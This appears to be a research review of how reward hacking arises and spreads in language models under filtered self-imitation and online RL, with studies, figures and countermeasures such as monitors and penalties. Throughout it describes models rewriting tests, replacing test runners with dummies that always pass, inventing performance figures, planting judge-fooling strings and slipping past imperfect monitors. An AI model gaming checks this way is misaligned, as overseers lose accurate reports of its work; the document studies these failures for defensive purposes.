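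As in the curriculum, every prompt in the 15-round experiment rewarded the hack, so repeated rounds could raise the hack rate, but there were no honest passes for hacks to replace. The researchers didn't test PPO or any other online method. They found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on honest answers written by GPT-4 raised hacking in most settings, compared with no training. They suggested that fine-tuning on almost any data may weaken a model's safeguards.

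### Training on samples with no hacks

If a filter removes every hack, the accepted hack share is zero, and the simple models in the theory section predict that hacking will disappear or at least decline. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) reports a case where hacking increased. Azarbal and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with visible tests, one of which was wrong, so only special-cased code could pass them all.

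1. Sample solutions under a system prompt that urges the model to pass the tests, even by special-casing. With this prompt, 28 per cent of the solutions were hacks.
2. Draw ten samples per problem and keep honest ones, using a language model as judge. They also inspected the data by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed, which left 146 examples.
3. Fine-tune the model on these examples with the hack-encouraging prompt removed.

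They trained a second copy on the same examples but kept the prompt. On new problems from the same source, the first copy hacked more than the untrained model, and the second hacked less.

The second copy more closely matches ordinary filtered self-imitation, which trains on the same prompts it samples from. Its result agrees with the gradient-fingerprint study, where the better of two screens cut the estimated hack rate in code. The first copy resembles the common practice of using a special prompt to get better samples, then training without it so that the model learns to behave as if the prompt were there.

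The solutions were honest, but the reasoning before them often focused on the tests. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the 146 examples, said it intended to pass them in 32 per cent and pointed out that one was wrong in 20 per cent. In some examples, it considered special-casing and then wrote correct code. Azarbal and colleagues concluded that the fine-tuning reinforced this reasoning along with the honest answers. When the prompt is present, the model can learn to have such thoughts in response to it, but without the prompt it learns to have them by default.

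A rival explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even when the text has no visible connection to the trait. It seems to work best between copies of the same base model. Azarbal and colleagues therefore trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's examples. Without the prompt, hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with. All of the models hacked more after training without the prompt than after training with it, so subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation. (These extra runs weren't self-imitation, since another model had written the examples.)

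The starting hack rate may explain why the direction changed. A model that rarely hacks may have more to learn from the suspicious reasoning, while one that hacks often may have more to learn from the honest answers. Readers of the post proposed this explanation and also suggested training on the answers alone, which Azarbal agreed would be valuable. Another reader suspected that the filter, by removing problems that are easy to hack, could leave a set in which the model talks about hacking but can't easily do it. Drawing ten samples per problem reduces that risk, because even a problem that the model usually hacks is likely to yield one honest solution.

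Azarbal and colleagues also trained on hacks alone. When they kept the prompt, this produced only slightly more hacking than training on honest solutions with the prompt removed. One reader objected that this comparison changes both the solutions and the prompt. When they removed the prompt in both cases, training on hacks increased hacking more than training on honest solutions did, so the mix of accepted samples still mattered.

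The evidence comes from one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. Azarbal and colleagues say this mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier models hack today. Online RL could reinforce the same kind of reasoning, since GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. But online RL normally trains on the prompt that produced the rollout, as the second copy did.

### The accepted hack share over repeated rounds

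A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that tracked the share of hacks among accepted samples across rounds of expert iteration when both honest work and hacks could pass the filter. The closest figures, from the gradient-fingerprint study, cover only one round. The steep rise that Moya and colleagues measured occurred under GRPO rather than expert iteration.

An experiment over several rounds would also need to report the hack rate, meaning the share of all samples that are hacks. Moya and colleagues point out that the hack share of accepted samples can fall even while hacks become more common, so they aimed their correction at the hack rate. For example, if hacks rise from 2 to 4 per cent of all samples while honest passes rise from 20 to 60 per cent, the hack share of accepted samples falls from 9.1 to 6.3 per cent, although users would encounter twice as many hacks.

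*Which Loopholes Get Found?* gives partial evidence on whether a model picks up hacks in proportion to their share of its training set. The researchers seeded models with 14 families of judge-fooling strings before RL. They used doses of 6, 24 and 80 out of 2,000 training examples, and rotated them across three runs so that each family received every dose. In 4,000 samples per set of problems, the models' tendency to produce the strings always followed the order of the doses. This doesn't establish whether the hacks' share would grow from one round of self-imitation to the next. That depends on whether a dose of 1.2 per cent (24 examples) produces more or less than 1.2 per cent of the next round's passes.

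*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes a system in which a small student model answers queries, a verifier accepts or rejects each answer, and a teacher model replaces the rejected ones. Training the student on its own accepted answers removes only the errors that the verifier can detect.

Suppose a student is right 65 per cent of the time, makes errors the verifier can detect 30 per cent of the time, and makes errors it can't detect 5 per cent of the time. If the student fits its accepted answers exactly, it will be right 92.9 per cent of the time and wrong 7.1 per cent. Its total error rate falls by four fifths, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong stays at 7.1 per cent. The verifier, which caught six in seven of the original errors, catches none of the remaining ones, which include ordinary mistakes as well as hacks.

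If the model instead learns a general strategy, the trend depends on how fast honest work improves. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) reports four independent runs, each with two rounds of self-training using an automatic verifier. The rate at which at least one of eight samples passed rose in both rounds, but the second gain was about a quarter of the first on easy tasks and just over half of it on hard ones. The second gain was smaller in all four runs on both sets of tasks.

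The study didn't measure hacking, but hacks would keep their advantage for longer if honest progress slowed. Suppose the honest pass rate in the earlier strategy example went from 30 to 40, 42.5 and 43.1 per cent, with each gain a quarter of the last. Hacking would then rise from 1 to 27 per cent of attempts over four rounds, compared with 8.4 per cent when honest skill kept improving quickly.

Wrong solutions that a verifier accepts can slow honest progress. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) compared six sets of training data for a coding model. Each had 944 examples, with the same number for each problem, and the sets differed only in the verifier's mistakes. Results were averaged over eight training seeds. When a quarter of the examples were wrong solutions that the verifier had accepted, the success rate on new problems fell by 1.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval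 0.95 to 2.23). When the verifier wrongly rejected three quarters of each problem's correct solutions, the rate fell by only 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The paper limits its conclusion that accepting wrong solutions does more harm to offline rejection sampling, where the filter decides which examples enter a training set of fixed size.

The wrong solutions weren't necessarily hacks, and the experiment measured coding success, not hacking. Still, the result suggests that a developer can use a strict screen, even one that rejects many honest solutions along with the hacks, as long as enough honest ones remain for each problem. That condition is hardest to meet on difficult prompts, where few honest solutions pass.

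## Experiments on online reinforcement learning alone

Other studies have run online RL without a filtered self-imitation arm and measured how soon hacking starts and how fast it spreads. Hacking became dominant within 100 steps in some studies and barely appeared in others, even with models from the same family.

### From one response in a thousand to four in five

*Steering RL Training* (2025) reports that a model found a loophole nobody had pointed out. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Submitted code could replace the function that was supposed to test it. The prompt mentioned the function's name but didn't say that the model could redefine it. Each step used 256 rollouts, 16 per prompt, and a run lasted 200 steps.

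Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 per cent of responses. If the researchers measured this rate on the test set, where they sampled ten answers to each of 113 problems, it represents one response out of 1,130. The true rate could then be anywhere from about 0.002 to 0.5 per cent.

In every run without countermeasures, hacks outnumbered correct solutions after about 80 to 100 steps, or 20,000 to 26,000 rollouts. The study defines this point as the onset of hacking. This threshold can be lower than the 50 per cent hack rate used in SimHack. The untrained model solved about 20 per cent of the training problems, so a hack rate slightly above 20 per cent might have been enough to count as onset.

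By the end of training, the model hacked in 79 per cent of test responses. In another 14 per cent, it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the test function. The function had a different name in training, so the model wasn't just repeating a memorised name. Some of its replacement functions checked nothing, and others checked only a few hardcoded cases.

If honest passes were still at about 20 per cent at onset, the odds of a hack had risen roughly 280-fold from the measured starting rate. On average, the odds doubled every 10 to 12 steps, though the growth may not have been steady. The strategy formula from the theory section suggests that each round of expert iteration would multiply the odds of hacking by 4.75 if hacks passed 95 per cent of the time and honest attempts 20 per cent. About four rounds would then produce the same increase. If the same total number of rollouts were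 split across four rounds, each round would have 5,000 to 6,400, and the first would contain about five hacks and more than 1,000 honest passes. Whether a model would learn a strategy from five examples is unknown, because the study did not test filtered self-imitation.

Hacking spreads much faster when it is already common, as the softmax model of online RL predicts. In Moya and colleagues' digit-replacement task, hacks made up about 39 per cent of responses at the start and took over within 320 rollouts, although the model and task also differed.

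The prompt's wording also affected the outcome. When the prompt explained that the test function raises an error if a test fails, the final hack rate was about 21 per cent. Some of the original hacking may therefore have happened because the model misunderstood what the function was for. But the researchers ran this variant only once, and hacking may simply have started later in that run.

### Dropping flagged samples or penalising them

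The same study tested two ways of using a monitor that flags hacks. Screening drops flagged rollouts from the update, while a penalty keeps them but subtracts the reward for a correct answer. With a monitor that identified every hack, the final hack rate was 0.9 per cent under screening and about zero under the penalty. Both groups of models also solved more problems than models trained without the loophole.

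The hack rate under screening was low but still rising slowly, even though no hack entered an update. *Steering RL Training* attributes the rise to correct solutions that also replaced the test function. These solutions passed the real tests and so weren't hacks, which meant the screen kept them and GRPO rewarded them. Similarly, Azarbal and colleagues found that training on honest solutions reinforced reasoning about the tests. A penalty gives more protection because a flagged hack scores worse than an honest pass in the same group, and GRPO then makes the hack less likely. Filtered self-imitation can use the same screen but not the penalty, because it never trains on the samples it rejects.

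With imperfect monitors, most runs either avoided hacking or reached hack rates of 40 to 60 per cent. Four screening runs and one penalty run ended with hack rates above 20 per cent. In one failed screening run, the monitor removed more than half of each batch, so the hacks it missed had a large influence on what remained. The same could happen to a filtered dataset. If 80 of 100 passing samples are hacks and a screen catches 90 per cent of them, the 8 hacks that remain make up 29 per cent of the training set.

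The failed penalty run shows that hacking can still increase reward when a monitor catches most hacks. A correct answer earned 3.5 points (3 for correctness and 0.5 for format), and most wrong answers earned 0.5. A flagged hack also earned 0.5, while one that the monitor missed earned 3.5. With 90 per cent of hacks flagged, the average hack earned 0.8 points, so hacking was still better than an honest failure on a problem the model couldn't solve. Raising the penalty from 3 points to 4 would have lowered the average to −0.1, but it would also have punished wrongly flagged honest answers more heavily.

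*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* later extended these tests beyond coding, adding two settings in which Qwen3-4B learns to hack. One is a medical chat that rewards sycophancy.

### Little hacking from larger Qwen3 models

EleutherAI saw the slow learning under RL in the same model family, mainly in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. Each of the 26 exploit types in its coding problems had its own flawed verifier, and a secure verifier checked for genuine solutions. The problem descriptions contained hints that could, in principle, let a model work out the exploit. The researchers varied the mix of exploits and the training settings, and tried giving the model feedback on its first attempt, but only prompts that asked for hacks made much difference.

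EleutherAI measured hacking by tracking the gap between the rewards from the flawed and secure verifiers. In one example run, this gap grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. If that reward came from the flawed verifier, about one in five of the additional passes was not a genuine solution. Some of the flawed verifiers had too few tests and passed honest code with bugs, so many of those passes weren't hacks, and the gap overstates the rise in hacking.

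Qwen3's generally low tendency to hack can't fully explain the result, since the smaller Qwen3-4B hacked in every LeetCode run. The number of exploits may matter more. On LeetCode, one trick worked on every problem, so each successful hack made the model more likely to hack on all the others. If EleutherAI's 26 exploits were spread evenly, each would have worked on about 29 of the roughly 750 problems, or 4 per cent. A model that learned one of them would rarely have had a chance to use it. EleutherAI didn't test this explanation, and some of its exploits were also hard for open models to carry out.

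Its fine-tuning experiments separate the ability to hack from the tendency to do so. After training on 371 examples of 13 exploit types, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS 20B each managed about 35 per cent of exploits from 13 other types when the prompt asked for hacks. When the prompt didn't ask, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25 per cent of cases, but Qwen3 did so in fewer than 5 per cent. During RL, a model may therefore fail to discover an exploit that it could carry out but almost never tries.

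### How the starting rate affects onset

The chance of discovering a hack depends on both its starting rate and the length of the run. If a hack appears with probability $p$ in each rollout and a run draws $N$ rollouts, the chance of sampling it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-pN}.$$

A full LeetCode run drew 51,200 rollouts. At the measured starting rate of 0.09 per cent, it would contain about 46 hacking attempts even if training never made them more common. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance of seeing at least one would be 40 per cent, and at 1 in 10 million, 0.5 per cent. The same calculation applies to filtered self-imitation with the same number of rollouts, so the methods differ before the first hack only if training on honest work changes how often hacks appear.

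*Which Loopholes Get Found?* estimates the number of rewarded hacks per GRPO step by multiplying a hack's starting rate by the probability that the verifier accepts it and by the 256 responses in each step. A hack that appears in 1.2 per cent of responses and passes half the time would be rewarded about 1.5 times per step. On LeetCode, the figure was at most 0.23, or no more than about one rewarded hack every four steps. GRPO gives rare successes extra weight, so a hack that was the only pass among its 16 rollouts would have had an advantage of about 3.9.

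Measuring rates far below one in a thousand by ordinary sampling takes a lot of samples. In later work, EleutherAI tried to estimate such rates with importance sampling, which makes the rare event happen more often and then corrects the estimate for that.

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on exploit solutions without any reasoning.
2. Have this copy write reasoning for each problem, and keep the opening words.
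3. Give those words to the original model as the start of its own reasoning, and record how often it goes on to exploit the problem.
4. Weight each exploit by how likely the original model was to write that opening itself, compared with the source that supplied it.

EleutherAI tested this on GPT-OSS 20B while teaching it exploits through supervised fine-tuning, which was cheaper and more predictable than RL. At the first checkpoint, the method estimated an exploit rate of 3 in a billion. Ordinary sampling, with 64 attempts per problem, gave a rate of about 3 in 10,000, or 100,000 times higher. The two estimates became much closer only once exploits were fairly common.

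The method failed early on because its openings steered the model towards deliberate exploitation, whereas most early exploits followed ordinary reasoning that happened to produce exploitative code. At one early checkpoint, the reasoning before 62.5 per cent of 56 exploits contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". Later, when exploits were common, this was true of only 17 per cent of 192 exploits.

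A pass/fail verifier rewards an accidental hack as much as a deliberate one, so the starting rate of hacking that matters for RL includes accidents. A developer who estimates this rate by searching a model's reasoning for signs of intent could badly underestimate it. The experiment can't show whether RL would turn those accidents into a deliberate strategy, because the model learned from exploit examples instead of rewards.

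The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. The trend across the first two checkpoints perfectly separated exploit types that later exceeded a 10 per cent rate from those that didn't. EleutherAI cautions that the test was easy, since it mostly involved distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data.

Once a hack is common enough to appear regularly, its starting rate is a poor predictor of when it will take over. Deng and colleagues found that models with a higher initial hack rate didn't always reach a 50 per cent hack rate sooner, and that a model that rarely hacked at first could find an exploit and amplify it quickly. The starting rate may therefore determine whether a run finds a hack at all, while the rest of the training recipe has more influence on how soon the hack takes over.

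### Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b

Larger models can also find exploits through RL alone. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a varied set of hackable coding environments. They didn't tell the models about the hacks or train them on documents describing any. Both models found their first hacks fairly easily and learned to hack reliably. Yudelson and Ivanov write that Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to find hacks without such documents or prompts.

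Yudelson and Ivanov helped the models explore by using a curriculum and changing the mix of environments as the models mastered some sooner than others. A hack learned in one environment could make related hacks more likely in another, much as earlier tasks prepared gpt-4o-mini for later ones in McKee-Reid and colleagues' curriculum. Yudelson and Ivanov did not use a KL penalty.

Kimi hacked less than GPT-OSS before training, and it never found a hack on SWE-Fixer, one of the software engineering environments. A low starting rate would explain that, but Yudelson and Ivanov also had more trouble finding good training settings for Kimi, and they consider their less successful RL a possible reason. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the starting rate.

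Many of the hacks depended on the details of the problem. In one group of environments, Yudelson and Ivanov varied the tests so that no single trick would work on every problem. Both models still found one that did, which was to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. It didn't become the most common hack, though Yudelson and Ivanov think it might have with more training. That would fit the idea that a hack spreads faster when it works on more prompts.

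The trained models also hacked more in unfamiliar environments, but they explored poorly, often stopping after the first exploit they tried. In a maze task, the model seldom looked for the file containing the reward function, but when it did, it exploited the flaw. A slight penalty on long responses during training may have discouraged searching. Khalifa and colleagues found that hacks learned on Countdown-Code also carried over to ordinary programming problems, although their models had trained on filtered data before RL.

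In another test, Yudelson and Ivanov added a prompt partway through training that strongly forbade hacking. Reward and hacking both fell, but soon rose again because the environments still rewarded the hacks. The models showed almost no broader misalignment on tests of character, sabotage or deception, so the growth of hacking didn't depend on it.

### Why online RL is not one condition

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* compared the online RL algorithms GRPO, RLOO and DAPO on Qwen3-VL models, which take images as well as text. It trained the models with an extreme reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and subtracted 1 point for any other response, then measured the share of outputs that a judge classified as hacking.

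| Algorithm | Share of outputs classified as hacking, 2 to 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% at all sizes |
| RLOO | 67–68% at all sizes |
| DAPO | 67.2% at 2 billion, 48.5% at 4 billion, 45.5% at 8 billion |

DAPO is a variant of GRPO that sets separate limits on how far an update can raise or lower a token's probability. According to the paper's abstract, GRPO was consistently the most resistant to reward hacking, but the paper's figure for DAPO at 8 billion parameters contradicts this. The ranking by speed was clear for the smallest model, which reached a high reward fastest with RLOO, then DAPO, then GRPO.

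The researchers suggest that the model learned the hack more slowly with GRPO because GRPO normalises rewards within each group. In a group of eight with one rewarded refusal, GRPO gives that response an advantage of 2.65, the same as it would if the rewards were 1 and 0. RLOO doesn't rescale the rewards, so its advantage is 6. But optimisers such as Adam cancel much of a constant difference in scale, so normalisation may not be the whole reason. The experiment also covers only one model family and uses a far cruder reward than most developers would.

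The other studies differ in more than their algorithms.

| Study | Model | Exploits available | What helped the model find them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Steering RL Training* | Qwen3-4B | One, on every problem | Prompt named the test function | Onset in 80–100 steps in every run |
| EleutherAI | Mainly Qwen3-8B and 14B | 26 types | Hints in the problem descriptions | Little hacking unless asked |
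| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b | Many, varying by environment | Curriculum | Reliable hacking, but not by Kimi on SWE-Fixer |
| Moya and colleagues | Qwen2-0.5B | One, on every prompt | Earlier fine-tuning on copied hints | 97% hacks after 320 rollouts |

Deng and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the training recipe matters, because they held the starting model fixed and still saw very different onset times across recipes. An experiment with one GRPO arm and one filtered arm would therefore compare only two recipes. To conclude that online RL generally leads to hacking faster, researchers would need to see the same ranking across several online algorithms and settings, and across different numbers of rounds and epochs in the filtered arm.

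### DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero

Comparisons between finished models are even less controlled. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks involving data, logs and code, with shortcuts available in the working environment. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the shortcuts in 0.6 per cent of evaluations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6) and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent (10.0 to 18.5). In one case, R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions, found that it looked only for a model file and three performance figures, and submitted an empty file with invented figures.

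The two models share an architecture and pretraining data. V3's later training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with RL directly from the pretrained model. In all four families of tasks, R1-Zero's hacking rate was between 12 and 16 per cent and V3's was below 1 per cent, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. But Thaman calls the comparison observational, because the entire post-training pipelines differ. The models may have trained on different tasks with different verifiers, and supervised fine-tuning isn't necessarily filtered self-imitation. The figures also don't show when hacking began or how quickly it spread.

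Thaman found a difference in the same direction between two OpenAI models. GPT-4o exploited shortcuts in 0.9 per cent of evaluations, compared with 11.8 per cent for o3, which was trained heavily with RL to reason. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had no recorded exploits on the standard tasks, although Thaman describes RL as one component of their training. On harder versions of the tasks, their rates were 1.8 and 1.2 per cent, while R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3 per cent. The harder versions offered the same shortcuts, but an honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12.

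## Filtered data followed by online reinforcement learning

Developers commonly fine-tune a model on accepted samples, so that it learns the format and can solve some of the problems, and then run online RL. Any hacks that the filter missed become part of the behaviour that RL starts from. Khalifa and colleagues measured the effect of a few such hacks using Countdown-Code, the arithmetic task with editable puzzle and test files, which let them count hacks exactly at each stage.

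### Eight models with and without filtered traces

They first ran GRPO on eight Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, without prior fine-tuning. The prompt told the model to return both files and said that it would earn a reward only if the test passed and the format was right. Two models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack, while the other six got better at the puzzles. Each run made five passes over at least 3,000 puzzles with eight rollouts per puzzle, so each of the six models had at least 120,000 chances to find a hack and have it reinforced.

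For the second experiment, o4-mini, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, wrote about 16,000 solutions with summaries of its reasoning. Khalifa's team kept the 15,599 that passed the test file. o4-mini sometimes rewrote the test when it couldn't solve a puzzle, and about 190 of the kept solutions (1.2 per cent) passed this way. The team fine-tuned the models on the whole set, including these, for five epochs and then ran RL on new puzzles.

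After fine-tuning, the models almost never hacked, so a developer testing them then would have found little cause for concern. Within 100 steps of RL, several models that had previously resisted hacking were exploiting the test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached peak hack rates of 80 to 90 per cent during training, and both solved fewer puzzles without hacking as their hack rates rose. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96.3 per cent of the time when it always chose the most probable next token, and 85.0 per cent when it sampled at random.

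Even so, the rate of reward hacking stayed near zero throughout for Llama3.1-8B and below 20 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Larger models were generally more susceptible, but training also updated only small add-on matrices in the four larger models, whereas it updated all the weights in the four smaller ones.

Qwen3-8B is a useful case because EleutherAI had found that Qwen 3 models rarely hacked unprompted after fine-tuning on exploits, but had not followed the fine-tuning with RL. The Countdown-Code result suggests that a model's low hack rate after fine-tuning can be a poor predictor of its hack rate after RL.

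### The number of hacks and their share

Khalifa and colleagues then built training sets of 2,000 traces in which 5, 10 or 20 per cent were hacks, fine-tuned three small models on each set and ran RL. The table shows the approximate hack rates the models reached.

| Model | 5% hacks | 10% and 20% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |

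In all three models, hacking began latest with the 5 per cent set. For Llama-3.2-3B, the dose affected only how quickly hacking spread.

The researchers attribute the effect to the share of hacks in the data. But the total was fixed at 2,000, so the number of hacks rose with the share, from 100 to 200 to 400, and the test can't separate the effect of the share from that of the number. The sets with 200 and 400 hacks also needed more than the original set of about 190, so some of their hacks were either repeats or new traces.

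Comparing the two experiments gives some support to the idea that the share of hacks in the training data matters. Llama-3.2-3B hacked less than 20 per cent of the time after training on about 190 hacks among 15,599 traces, but about 80 per cent of the time after training on 100 hacks among 2,000. However, the smaller set also contained far fewer honest solutions, so the model may have been worse at arithmetic when RL began, and its honest attempts may have earned reward less often.

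Honest traces may have reduced hacking in one model. Qwen2.5-3B reached a hack rate of about 60 per cent under RL alone, but levelled off at 19 per cent when RL followed fine-tuning on the set with 5 per cent hacks. The first figure comes from a final evaluation and the second from a training curve, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

A higher starting rate also speeds up hacking when there is no fine-tuning stage. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a small Llama model wrote stories and earned a hidden reward for using a particular word. A word that initially appeared in 1.56 per cent of stories reached half of them in 18 steps, while one that initially appeared in 0.16 per cent was still just short of half after 100. The rarer word fitted the stories less well, which may have slowed its spread further.

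Other parts of the training recipe can matter as much as the starting rate. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to choose four orderings of the same kind of coding prompts. Compared with four standard orderings, these delayed the point at which half of rollouts were hacks by an average of 96.6 per cent. In one of their environments, the model could pass by satisfying only the example tests in the prompt. At first, more of these passes came from ordinary wrong solutions than from obvious hardcoding, but hardcoding eventually dominated. Counting all the errors in a filtered dataset therefore doesn't show which ones RL will amplify.

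### Rewriting the test or moving the target

Khalifa and colleagues examined the hacks of two Countdown-Code models in detail and found that they cheated in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had trained on the o4-mini traces, rewrote the test file in virtually every hack. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had trained only with RL, changed the target to match an expression it could compute and never edited the test file.

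Both approaches appear in published attempts at the same puzzle, in which the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 must be combined to make 57. One solution is 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10. The 3B model tried three sums, suggested that the target might be unreachable and changed it to 175, the value of its last sum. The 7B model claimed that an exhaustive search of simple combinations had failed, submitted an empty expression and made the test return "True".

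Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the traces taught a particular exploit as well as a willingness to cheat. That is plausible, because o4-mini's hacks also disabled the test. However, the two models also differ in size, so a cleaner comparison would use the same model trained with and without the traces. Whatever the cause, the difference in exploits matters for monitoring, because an alarm triggered by changes to the test file would have caught almost all of the 7B model's hacks and none of the 3B model's.

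On ordinary programming problems, the models that had trained on the traces switched to hardcoding the answers to visible tests. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, the accepted hack share rose from 4 per cent in the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to 41 per cent after fine-tuning and RL, and from 3 to 38 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In Qwen3-8B, nearly all of the rise came during RL, from 3 per cent after fine-tuning to 17 per cent at the end. On harder LeetCode problems, the three models finished between 10 and 14 per cent. These figures are less exact than those for Countdown-Code because they rely on a language model's labels, which agreed only moderately to substantially with human ones.

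### Removing the hacks before RL

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the hacks in the data caused the later collapse by removing all of them, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rest and repeating the RL run. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the model ended up solving about 78 per cent of puzzles honestly, more than with any other remedy they tried. Because the RL stage was unchanged, this is strong evidence that the hacks caused the collapse and that fine-tuning on o4-mini's traces was otherwise harmless.

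This result doesn't show that clean data protects every model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hadn't learned to hack under RL alone, so removing the hacks from the data returned it to conditions in which it already didn't hack. The researchers didn't report the same test for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, both of which had found hacks without the traces.

Intervening during RL, after the model had learned from the hacks, had mixed results. Prompts that forbade tampering cut the hack rate below 20 per cent, but honest performance fell to zero with the stricter wording and settled near 40 per cent with the milder one. With inoculation prompting, the model was told to exploit the loophole during RL, but not at test time. It hacked nearly always in training and almost never in testing, though its honest performance fell early on and only partly recovered.

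Subtracting 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward for a hack also brought hacking below 20 per cent, and honest performance kept improving. Larger penalties worked better, which GRPO's formula helps to explain if every rollout earns the same format reward. In the earlier group of two honest passes, one hack and five failures, the hack's advantage is +1.29 without a penalty and +0.90, +0.44 and −0.07 under the three penalties. But if the hack is the only pass among eight rollouts, its advantage remains +2.65 under all three, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. A partial penalty therefore reduces a hack's advantage only where the model also produces honest passes, which is another reason to expect hard prompts to sustain hacking.

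### What changes when the samples are the model's own

In the Countdown-Code experiment, a stronger teacher wrote the traces, so the experiment doesn't test filtered self-imitation. Some of its lessons should still apply to a model's own samples, because a filter based on the proxy reward keeps successful hacks whoever wrote them, and RL rewards a rollout regardless of how the model learned to produce it.

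The filter could do more harm with a weaker model's samples. O4-mini passed about 97.5 per cent of the time, so filtering barely changed the share of hacks. If a model passed only 20 per cent of the time, hacking in about one sample in 400 would be enough for hacks to make up 1.2 per cent of the accepted set.

The most striking result may not carry over to self-imitation, however. Six of the eight models didn't learn to hack under RL alone, so their own accepted samples would probably have contained few or no hacks. They got the exploit from o4-mini, and self-imitation has no outside source. A teacher's text also differs more from what the model would write, so fine-tuning on it may change the model more.

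*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a related contrast with a judge as the verifier. Keyword matching flagged 75.2 per cent of responses for claiming to meet the grading criteria when RL followed imitation of a teacher, compared with 1.7 per cent when the model had first learned from a teacher's feedback on its own answers.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* comes closer to self-imitation, because its researchers planted the judge-fooling strings, such as a lone opening brace, among Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's own correct answers. The untouched model produced such strings in only 19 of 174,760 responses. In three control runs without planted strings, none of them took hold during 300 steps of GRPO. In the three matching runs with planted strings, one took hold every time. (The researchers counted a string as having taken hold when its share of successful hacks rose by at least 5 percentage points in two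 consecutive evaluations.)

The effect grew with the dose. With the four main judges, there were 112 pairings of a run and a type of string at each dose. The string took hold in none of them at a dose of 0.3 per cent, in two at 1.2 per cent and in seven at 4.0 per cent. The lowest dose probably produced too few uses of the string for RL to reinforce. If the model used a string in 0.3 per cent of responses, a step of 256 responses would contain fewer than one on average, and in the main runs a string took hold only if the judge would initially reward at least 1.92 such responses per step. The LeetCode model in *Steering RL Training* started well below that threshold and still came to hack most of the time, so the threshold isn't general.

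These main runs included 14 types of string at once, which meant replacing about a quarter of the training answers. The researchers therefore added six runs with only two types each, which together made up 3 to 3.8 per cent of the data. In all six, a planted string became established in the model's answers.

The study's results also suggest that repeated self-imitation could make a string that fools the judge more common. When a string appeared in 4 per cent of the accepted samples used for fine-tuning, the model then used it in about 4 per cent of all its responses. If a judge accepted every response containing the string, its share of the next round's accepted samples would be higher, because the judge would reject many of the other responses. On hard prompts, the more easily fooled judges accepted only 19 to 23 per cent of responses early in RL, so the string would appear in roughly 17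 to 21 per cent of accepted samples. On easy prompts, where these judges accepted 61 to 67 per cent, it would appear in 6 or 7 per cent.

The strategy formula predicts this growth because the hack works on new problems more reliably than honest maths does. Nobody ran the second round, so this remains a calculation. A short fixed string is also much easier to learn than an edit to a test file, and the researchers planted the strings instead of waiting for the model to produce them. The experiment shows that RL can amplify hacks that make up a few per cent of otherwise self-generated data, but it doesn't show how often a model's own accepted samples would contain that many.

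### Xiaomi's corrections before RL

A developer can also use a model's own hacks to train against hacking. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that MiMo models tended to reward hack in early experiments. When asked to repair existing software, they often looked up the published fix. For example, when asked to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest, MiMo installed a newer version and read the corrected source code.

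The engineers turned such cases into examples for mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and the final fine-tuning and RL. In each example, MiMo reflected on its faulty reasoning, rewrote the step where it had gone wrong and continued with the task as intended. The original mistake was still recognisable in the rewritten reasoning, and the correction was explicit.

This approach could reinforce suspicious reasoning along with the honest solution, a risk that Azarbal and colleagues identified. The explicit correction may prevent that, since the model learns to reject the shortcut as well as to consider it. Xiaomi says the examples improved the model's alignment, but doesn't support this by comparing hack rates for otherwise identical models trained with and without them.

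Besides using the examples, the engineers removed leftover solutions and later code history from the training environments, restricted network access and had a dedicated agent search for further exploits until it could find none. During RL, a grading model reset the reward of confirmed hacks to zero before GRPO compared the rollouts. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2 per cent throughout the final RL runs of both MiMo-V2.6 models.

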